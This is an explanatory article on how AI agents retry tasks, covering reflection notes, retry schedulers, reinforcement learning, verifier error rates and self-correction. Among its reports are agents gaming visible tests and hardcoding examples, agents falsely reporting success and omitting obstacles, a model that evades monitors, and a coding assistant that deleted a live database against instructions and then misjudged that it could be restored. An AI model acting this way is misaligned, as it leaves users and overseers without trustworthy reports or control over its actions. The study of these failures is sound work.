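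1. The agent divides the bill by the number of people and rounds down. For a bill of $10.00 and three people, the function returns $3.33 three times. A test fails with the message "expected total 10.00, got 9.99".
2. The agent adds whatever is missing to the first share, which gives $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. That test passes, but a bill of $10.01 leaves two spare cents and produces $3.35, $3.33 and $3.33. A second test fails because two of the shares differ by two cents.
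3. The agent hands out the spare cents one at a time from the start of the list, which gives $3.34, $3.34 and $3.33. All its tests pass, and it submits the function.
4. The grader rejects the function without giving a reason. The spare cents should have gone to the last two people, and none of the agent's tests checked this.

The first two corrections were easy because each failed test came with specific numbers. A total that is one cent short strongly suggests a rounding error. The grader's bare rejection is much less informative, since almost any part of the function could be wrong.

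If the test program had crashed in step 1 because of a lost connection, the agent would have been right to repeat the command. After step 4 the attempt is over, and a memory-free retry would begin with an empty file. The retry might succeed if the agent had missed the last instruction by chance, but it would fail again if the agent always misses that instruction.

Agents that operate desktop software get their feedback from screenshots. After the agent clicks "Save", the next screenshot might show the same form with a red border around the date field. The agent has to notice the border and work out that the date is missing or in the wrong format, so a screenshot can be easier to misread than an error message even when it contains the necessary information.

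An agent can get some information only by using the result of one step to take the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent must look up the film to learn the director's name before it can look up the director. Unless the model already knows or guesses the answer, a single attempt with two searches may succeed where a thousand attempts with one search each would fail.

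### Notes from one attempt to the next

After an attempt ends, the harness can give the next attempt a full record of it or a short note about it. The best-known method of writing such notes is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An evaluator, which can be a program or another model, judges the agent's attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and writes a note explaining what went wrong and what to do differently. The harness then resets the task and adds the note to the agent's context for the next attempt. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes, and the model's weights do not change.

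One test used AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. The harness stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. Without them, it stopped improving after six or seven attempts, and its completion rate ended about 22 percentage points lower.

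In one task the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt it picked up a mug from a desk that had a lamp, went to a second desk, and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. The agent wrote in its note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and recorded which desk the lamp was on. On the second attempt it went to that desk, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. It still took the mug first, so the lamp's location was probably the useful part of the note, and the explanation of the failure may not have helped.

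Shinn and colleagues also tested agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They gave the agent the relevant passages, so the test measured only its reasoning. Adding a written reflection to a plain record of the previous attempt raised accuracy by eight points over the record alone. A full record can still be valuable, and it helped agents in Xie and colleagues' robot tests.

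For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran them, reflected on any failures and revised the program before submitting it. This raised GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80% to 91%. On 50 harder problems in the language Rust, the researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
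| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether a program was already correct, and it broke some that were. With tests but no reflection, it found errors but failed to fix them. Each difference was only four problems, and later models are much better at fixing code from an error message alone. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the full method scored 77%, three points below GPT-4 alone, because more wrong programs passed the agent's own tests.

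Notes did not help in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four attempts because the agent was not improving and its notes were not useful. They concluded that the method works poorly on tasks that require very varied exploration.

### Notes compared with a fresh start

An agent that improves over six attempts with notes might have improved just as much without them. To separate the effect of notes from that of retrying, *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of notes with memory-free retry under the same limits. It tested three inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and GLM-4.7-FlashX, in two environments. The models attempted 100 shopping requests in WebShop and ten versions of each of 64 small web-page exercises in MiniWoB.

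Each agent had up to six attempts at a task and stopped at its first success. For a given model and task, every method shared the same recorded first attempt, so none could benefit from a lucky start. If that attempt failed, each method processed the failure in its own way and had five attempts left. The agent always restarted from the beginning of the task and could not resume from a promising point in the middle. In WebShop it received the same request again, while in MiniWoB it received a new version of the same exercise, so only general lessons carried over.

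Besides Reflexion, the researchers tested two newer methods. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single sheet of advice and rewrites it after each failure. ACE keeps a "playbook" to which it only adds. The designers of both methods meant them to carry lessons from one task to another, and Bai and colleagues adapted them to learn only from failures on the current task. The results therefore don't show how well these two methods work in their original role. The researchers also tested a scheduler of their own, called VEX². The table gives the share of tasks solved within six attempts:

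| Environment and model | No memory | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | ACE (adapted) | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| MiniWoB, GLM | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% | 61% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
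| WebShop, GLM | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% | 58% |

None of the three existing methods beat memory-free retry in all six settings. Reflexion did better than retry in four settings and worse in two. Its largest gain (16 points) and largest loss (four points) were both in WebShop. ACE did better than retry in five settings, and Dynamic Cheatsheet in only two.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Reflexion's 16-point gain is clear (95% interval of 8 to 25 points), but its four-point loss could be chance, since the interval runs from a loss of 12 to a gain of 4. The best evidence that notes can do harm comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet with the GLM model, which lost 11 points in WebShop (interval of 3 to 19) and about three in MiniWoB. ACE had three clear gains, the largest being 14 points.

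The effect of notes may depend on how many of a model's failures are random. In WebShop, retrying without memory recovered a quarter of GLM's first-attempt failures, and all three existing kinds of notes made GLM worse. Retrying recovered only 10% of DeepSeek's failures and 15% of GPT-5.4 nano's, and all three kinds of notes made those models better. An agent that would often succeed by trying again has more to lose from bad advice. But this pattern rests on only three models, and it does not appear in MiniWoB.

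The comparison also gave each method the same number of attempts, but not the same amount of computing. GPT-5.4 nano processed 3.6 times as much text per WebShop request with Reflexion as without memory. With the computing Reflexion used, the agent could have made more attempts without memory, though each extra attempt recovered few failures.

#### How a wrong diagnosis spoils later attempts

A failed attempt usually has more than one possible explanation. In the bill-splitting example, the agent knows only that the grader rejected its function. It might write a note blaming refunds, because it never tested a negative bill. Later attempts would then handle refunds carefully but still give the spare cents to the wrong people. After each further rejection, the agent might refine how it handles refunds instead of rereading the instructions. An agent without the note would have no reason to think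 about refunds and might notice the overlooked instruction.

Bai and colleagues describe a similar case in WebShop, where GPT-5.4 nano had to buy a make-up foundation in a shade called MN4. On the first attempt it bought a product in the right shade, but scored only 0.67 out of 1 because the purchase did not fully match the request. With Reflexion, it then tried a different product without selecting MN4. For its remaining four attempts it went back to the first product in MN4, which had already failed, and never tried another product in that shade.

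The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and agents with notes do not usually repeat themselves so literally. In a separate experiment with an older model, GPT-4o mini, agents exactly repeated an earlier failed series of actions in 11% of later AlfWorld attempts when they could see their notes and in 38% when they could not. None of the exact repeats succeeded, but most attempts that did something new also failed (about 80% in AlfWorld and 94% on the Wikipedia questions). Notes can therefore make an agent change its actions without leading it to a better plan.

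That experiment also varied how often the agent saw its notes. In AlfWorld, an agent that always saw them had solved 76.1% of tasks after three attempts, compared with 67.2% for one that never did. After six attempts, the agent with notes was still at 76.1%, while the one without had reached 74.6%. An agent that saw its notes before about three quarters of its later attempts finished highest, at 81.3%, although the differences between these final scores could be due to chance. On the Wikipedia questions, agents with notes finished at 49%. Agents without notes improved from 36% to 50% by retrying, whereas in the original Reflexion experiment, retrying without notes had not solved any of the failed questions.

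Agents with and without notes often solved different tasks. In AlfWorld, the agent with notes solved 15 tasks that the agent without notes missed, but missed 13 that the other solved. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs, but it is also consistent with notes helping with some failures and misleading the agent about others.

#### Keeping alternatives open

VEX² is meant to use what an agent has learned without committing every remaining attempt to a single explanation. After each failure, a language model receives the task, the complete record of failed attempts and the number of attempts left. It lists what the record supports, proposes several plans and divides the remaining attempts among them. It then writes guidance for the next attempt, and the agent receives the whole response. If that attempt fails, the model divides the remaining attempts again, using the longer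 record. When one attempt is left, the model is instructed to choose the most promising plan and stop exploring.

In the foundation case, the record showed that the agent had successfully selected the shade MN4, so the scheduler kept the shade and treated the product as the possible error. It gave three of the five remaining attempts to a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the first product's options, and none to repeating the same purchase. On the second attempt, the agent bought a different product in MN4 and succeeded.

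VEX² beat memory-free retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points in MiniWoB and 8 to 17 in WebShop. Both gains with GLM could be due to chance, but the other four are unlikely to be. In WebShop, VEX² solved 16 requests with DeepSeek and 17 with GPT-5.4 nano that memory-free retry missed, and it solved every request that memory-free retry did. With GLM, it solved 15 that memory-free retry missed but failed seven that memory-free retry solved, so even a scheduler that keeps alternatives open can lead an agent away from a solution it would have found without it.

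It is less clear how much of the gain comes from keeping alternatives open, because the experiment did not test this separately from the other things VEX² gives its scheduler: the complete record of actions, a count of the remaining attempts and three worked examples. With GPT-5.4 nano, VEX² scored only about one point higher than Reflexion in each environment. The method's inventors also designed the comparison, and they did not test the strongest models or tasks in which a mistake can't be undone.

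### Trial and error during training

Reinforcement learning is scored practice during training, usually with several attempts at each task. It changes the model's weights, so the model can use what it has learned on new tasks without notes in its context. For example, after practicing on thousands of programming problems with strict tests, a model might handle the spare cents correctly in its first draft.

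Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them dependable at things they could already do occasionally. The argument centres on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared how models did on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models, usually called base models, caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

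In one training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. This can happen when training makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate rises from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only one. Likewise, Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

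Part of the reason is that the model learns from its own attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, training has no correct solution to reinforce. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that all eight fail. The model therefore often learns nothing from the problems that could improve it most. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training problems, can overcome this obstacle.

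Because a base model given hundreds of attempts could reach the right number by luck, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also found that a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions improved at every number of attempts, presumably because those solutions contained methods it lacked.

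#### The case for new abilities

Some later studies found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned separate operations. Two such operations might be reversing a word and doubling each of its letters. The researchers withheld examples that combined the operations, but the model learned to combine them through reinforcement learning and could then do so in new settings.

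*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can enable a model to complete long solutions by improving the short steps within them. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably fail in all of 256 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts. By the test that Yue and colleagues used, the trained model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it has only become more reliable at each step. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

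Longer training may also matter. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL project's argument that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training on tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. Zhai and colleagues tested this by training a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 questions that required a search tool. They then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the base model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. On 100 mathematics problems without a search tool, the trained model gained three and lost three.

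They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks that require a sequence of searches. The result favors this conclusion, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Their comparison with another training method is more convincing. A copy of the model that learned to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73 of the test questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved.

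#### When training is likely to help

Qu tries to reconcile the two sides by asking what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning will mostly make it do so more often. If it can carry out every step but almost never combines them, training may teach it the combination, as long as it sometimes succeeds during practice. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models that had mastered every step still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved but describes a similar view as the current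 consensus.

Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so they cannot settle what large-scale training achieves. There is less dispute that training by trial and error improves reliability, and Milletarì and Kundu saw this in a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. A user who gives an agent one attempt at each task benefits from such training whether or not it gave the model a new ability. If the model almost never solves a task, more practice on it will probably achieve little until developers add worked examples or easier versions.

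## Why a retry needs a trustworthy check

Ten attempts at a task are no more useful than one if nobody can tell which succeeded. An agent with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a user who picks one of the ten results at random still has only a 20% chance of getting a correct one. To do better, the user needs a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. The retry formula assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes, and few real tasks have one.

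### The limit that a verifier sets

A verifier can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. Each attempt then yields an accepted right answer with probability *pt* and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. If the agent retries until the verifier accepts something, the probability that the accepted answer is right is

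*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula because the harness discards every rejected attempt. The accepted answer is a single attempt that passed the check, whether it was the first or the fiftieth.

Take *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1. Of 100 attempts, 20 are right, and the verifier accepts 19 of them. It also accepts 8 of the 80 wrong ones. That makes 27 accepted answers, of which 19, or 70%, are right. Further attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but the proportion of right answers stays the same:

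| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 18.1% | 38.9% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% |
| no limit | 70.4% | 29.6% | 0% |

Lowering *f* helps much more than raising *t*. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 70% to 71%. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the share would rise to 96%. To reach 99%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 400.

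On a task that the agent cannot do at all, every acceptance is a mistake. With *f* = 0.1, the chance of a false acceptance is 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten. Without the retries, the user would usually have learned that the agent had failed.

The share of accepted answers that are right also falls with more attempts when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose *p* is 0.4 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half, so the average is still 0.2. With one attempt per task, 70% of accepted answers are right, as before. With up to ten attempts, only 52% are right, because the agent finishes nearly all the feasible tasks early, while later attempts at the impossible ones keep adding false acceptances.

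### How often different verifiers err

A proof checker is the best verifier available. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so its *f* is practically zero, and an agent can keep trying until its budget runs out. If the checker times out on a correct proof, the agent only has to try again, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

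This made it possible to trust the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is far too long for anyone to read. People had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture and that the proof assumed nothing extra, and a computer could check the rest. However many false starts Claude made, none could remain in the finished proof. This is probably part of why AI proved such a theorem before it could give dependable help with everyday tasks, where no program can check whether the help was right.

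A full test suite is nearly as good. It compares the result with everything the task requires, as the airline test's grader does. But whoever writes the tests has to know the right answer, or at least all the properties it must have. Benchmark designers usually know this, but someone with a new problem often doesn't.

With a partial test suite, *f* depends on whether the tests cover the mistakes the agent tends to make. In the bill-splitting example, the agent's own tests never checked who received the spare cents, so that mistake would pass on every attempt.

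A model judge can assess work that is hard to test with a program, such as a written report, but it makes more mistakes than a good test suite. The human recheck of ShellBench's judge implies that the judge accepted about 92% of the criteria that were met and 16% of those that were not.

An agent checking its own work is the weakest common form of verification. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. For each run, they rebuilt the computer's state from the point when the agent first had a complete solution, ran the official grader, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks, which included running tests and inspecting files. The agents checked their work over 99% of the time and passed 90% of their right solutions, but they missed almost four in ten wrong ones. Only about 52% of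 the solutions that passed their checks were right.

How often agents wrongly report success on robot tasks can vary widely. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agents could end an attempt when they had finished or could not continue, and had to state whether they had succeeded. They wrongly reported success in 15% to 34% of failed attempts. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and OpenAI's Codex in 70.9%. The explicit option of reporting failure may have made false claims less common in *CodeActionBench*. Some attempts there also ended at the budget limit before the agent could report anything.

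*RUIBench* also tested whether the failures were visible. A fresh model judge, shown only the final images the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents therefore often had the evidence they needed but misjudged it. Automatically repeating failed actions did not help the agents complete more tasks, because every movement can succeed while the task as a whole fails.

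The table applies the formula to the measured error rates, assuming an agent that is right on 20% of attempts:

| Verifier | Accepts right work (*t*) | Accepts wrong work (*f*) | Accepted work that is right, if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | varies | practically 0% | practically 100% |
| Model judge, single criteria in ShellBench | 92% | 16% | 59% |
| Agent's own report, *CodeActionBench* | 88–98% | 15–34% | 42–62% |
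| Agent's own checks, Luo and colleagues | 90% | about 38% | 37% |

These rates come from different tasks, so small differences between the rows mean little. The rates also depend on the evidence available. A model judge that can run a program will probably catch more errors than one that can only read it.

### Retrying against weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of partial tests on short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem, and kept the programs that passed the original tests. They then ran versions of the tests with many more cases to see which programs were correct.

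Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. In one problem, a function had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

For some weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could make these models as accurate. This qualifies the earlier result in which five attempts with DeepSeek's cheap model beat one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, but a programmer fixing a new bug has no such tests to pick out the right attempt.

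A wrong program that passes the tests can also do harm, for example by opening a security hole. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave one point for a correct accepted program and subtracted points for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free, and with a high enough penalty it was best to make no attempts.

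In the earlier example, each attempt at a problem with *p* = 0.2 has a 19% chance of earning one point and an 8% chance of losing four, for an average loss of 0.13 points. With the same verifier, an attempt at *p* = 0.5 gains about 0.28 points on average. Later attempts go mostly to problems with a low *p*, so they lose points on average.

The models are long out of date, and current ones would solve nearly all of these problems on the first attempt. The effect also came largely from the problems with the weakest tests, and some models could benefit from many more attempts when penalties were low. But the formula applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

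### When the agent can see the tests

Unlike an agent retrying without memory, an agent that sees its test scores while it works can fit its work to the tests, deliberately or not, and so gradually raise *f*.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed how large this effect can be. The study asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent had to build the new agent from scratch. It received a full written description of what the customer wanted and two example cases, and it could submit versions to get scores and feedback on those examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which also tested requirements from the description that the examples didn't cover.

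Five models made 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch. Eleven attempts ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The average on the hidden cases for all 50 attempts was 11.2, so a high score on the visible examples gave practically no indication of how well an agent would do on the hidden ones. In one of the eleven, the coding agent had written the two visible examples directly into the program.

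The same thing happened when agents had to improve an existing agent's score on a benchmark, even though the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted the tasks by keyword and wrote special instructions for the categories that appeared in the visible cases. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 points on the hidden ones.

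Overfitting to the examples was only part of the problem. In 58% of the hidden runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the newly built agent failed a basic validity check, usually because it crashed or ran out of time. When they repeated the ten tasks with more time per case and also required the agent's work to be traceable, scores averaged 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, a smaller but still large gap. Language models graded these tasks, and the main comparison included no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

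Withholding the examples would not have solved the problem. Agents given no examples scored zero on the PDF task and 4.2 on a task that involved turning documents into slides. With two examples they scored about 34 on each, and with four they did no better. Telling them to write extra cases and run their agent from start to finish raised the PDF score by about ten points, which was within the normal variation between runs, and left the average slide score almost unchanged. A customer can still get a trustworthy measure by keeping some tests back for the final decision, as the researchers did.

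### Self-correction without outside feedback

An agent without tests can still reread its answer and try to improve it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no tool results, correct answers or comments from anyone else.

An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after a review. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises other work from this period, in which leading models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

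When a model reviews its own answers, it can change right answers to wrong ones as well as fix mistakes, and a more accurate model has more right answers to lose. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right at first. Fixing a fifth of the wrong answers gains four percentage points, but changing one in 20 of the right answers to a wrong one cancels that gain. Some early studies that reported success avoided this risk by using the correct answers to guide revision, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, but a user with a new question doesn't have the correct answer.

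Stav and colleagues tested five more recent models and found that the benefit depended on how easily the model could check its answer. In the logic problem SAT, the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but anyone can check one by filling in the values. The researchers also used BBEH, a varied set of difficult reasoning questions. The table shows the share of answers that were right before and after review, and how many changed in each direction:

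| Model and task | Before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |

On SAT, the model can verify its own work fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, Haiku changed many answers but was poor at identifying which ones needed changing. Averaged across all the models, reviews raised scores on every benchmark, so the blanket negative conclusion of 2023 no longer holds. However, a review also uses more computation than a single answer, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether an equal amount of extra reasoning before the first answer would have helped as much.

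Stronger models gained less, perhaps because they already check their reasoning before they answer. Their remaining errors may also be harder to see. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

Models also overlook mistakes in their own text that they would catch in text from another source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected the same kind of error in each. By its measure, Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 41% of the errors in its own output that it had the knowledge to catch. Starting the model's continuation with a word such as "But" or "However" led models to correct more errors, so they had the ability but did not use it by default.

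Developers can train this ability. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning to teach models to revise their answers. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on those checks and repairs. This raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models on command-line tasks by 10 to 17 percentage points.

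Self-correction helps much more when an agent can run its work and get outside feedback. The ten agents in Luo and colleagues' main study improved by an average of 25 points between their first complete solution and their final one. But they repaired only about half of the errors they detected, ranging from 24% for the worst agent to 76% for the best. The agents that repaired more errors also solved more tasks overall.

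### Obstacles missing from the final report

Users can often judge an agent's work only by its own report. Suppose an agent has to add up a year's invoices and cannot find the file for March. If it says so, the user can supply the file and ask for another attempt. If it adds up the other eleven months without mentioning the gap, the user has no reason to ask for a retry, and an agent retrying with no memory of the first attempt would still be missing the file.

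In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under "Blocker Deception". The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced the omissions. Still, the finding shows that a more capable model does not necessarily write more trustworthy reports.

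A second model can monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning for problems the agent didn't report, but this check may be getting weaker. The system card states that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that reading a model's reasoning will lose most of its value as a safeguard where it matters, although he thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage for now.

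In AgentSWE, nine final reports contradicted the coding agent's own records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the reports that admitted partial failure contradicted the records. A user can therefore usually believe an agent that admits a problem, but should check one that claims success.

### Affordable attempts and reversible actions

Even with a good verifier, retries have to cost less than the result is worth. With the verifier from the first example, an agent at *p* = 0.2 needs an average of 5.3 attempts to get one correct answer accepted. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports average costs per task of about $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2 on tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. At those prices, an accepted correct answer would cost about $21 or $140 if both models had *p* = 0.2, though their *p*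 would differ on a real task.

Checking costs money too. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested 15 agents on finding bugs in interactive software. The best, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor harness, passed 59% of the tasks, at an average of 12 minutes and $6.41 per task. Human checking can easily cost more than the attempts. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each result and could do the job alone in an hour, an agent with *p* = 0.2 wastes that person's time, because it needs five attempts on average to succeed, and those take 100 minutes to check.

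A retry also requires a way back to the starting state. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding assistant. By his account, he had told the assistant to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies, so a new attempt would have started with an empty database.

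The assistant then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and it worked. The assistant had been unreliable both in deciding whether to take the action and in judging whether it could be reversed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one.

An agent working on a separate copy of a database can make mistakes, start again as often as necessary, and change the live data only after a result has passed its checks. This does not work for actions that reach other people. An agent can redraft an email to a customer repeatedly, but it cannot take the email back once the customer has read it, so the check has to come before the agent sends the email.

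## Failures that persist across repeated attempts

Even with a perfect check and a clean reset, a retry helps only if the agent does something different. This can happen by chance, as when a robot fails to grip an object once and succeeds the next time. If the plan is flawed, the agent usually has to work out why it failed, and even the strongest models often get this wrong.

### Slips and traps

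Xie and colleagues built LEAF, a set of 40 simulated robot tasks published in November 2026, to test whether agents learn from their own failures. A general-purpose model controls a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, and each task has a hidden feature that defeats the obvious approach. In one task, the agent has to open a lock whose key turns only anticlockwise, and most agents first try clockwise. In another, it has to pick up a card that is too thin to grip while it lies flat. The solution is to slide the card over the edge of the board and grasp the part that sticks out.

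The researchers distinguish slips from traps. A slip is a small, random error in execution, such as a missed grasp, and repeating the action usually fixes it. A trap is a flaw in the plan that causes systematic failure, so an agent that keeps the same plan will fail again even if it acts more carefully.

Each task comes in three versions, for a total of 120 versions. To make sure that every version was solvable, but not by the standard approach, the researchers ran two scripted controllers on it. The one that knew the hidden feature completed the task, and the one that took the standard approach failed.

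After each command, the agent receives two camera images and a reading of the arm's position. It is told only whether it succeeded, and only after it ends the attempt or runs out of budget. It has up to three attempts. In 34 of the tasks, the scene returns to its starting state between attempts, with the same hidden feature. In the other six, the agent continues from the state it left, because part of the task is to repair disturbances such as items knocked off a tray.

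| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |

Much of this success came from correcting mistakes. GPT-6 Astra solved 60 versions on the first attempt, but only eight without a mistake. It kept hold of the object on 40% of first grasps, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, but made up for this by correcting its own mistakes about twice as often.

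Some kinds of trap were much harder than others. On the first attempt, the two leading models solved at least two thirds of the tasks in which the arm was miscalibrated, something got knocked out of place, or the usual method was physically impossible. They solved only 20% of tasks with misleading shapes, such as transparent parts, and 33% of tasks with hidden physical properties, such as an off-centre weight.

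### Retrying with and without history

Xie and colleagues also ran retries without memory on the 34 tasks that reset, to separate learning from the effect of extra chances. Both kinds of retry followed the same first attempt.

GPT-6 Astra solved 45% of these versions on the first attempt. Two retries without memory raised this to 62%, while two retries with the full history raised it to 86%. Retries without memory recovered about three in ten of its initial failures, and retries with history recovered about three in four. Opus 5.5 went from 44% to 58% without memory and to 79% with it. The weaker models gained less from history, about 13 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 11 for DeepSeek.

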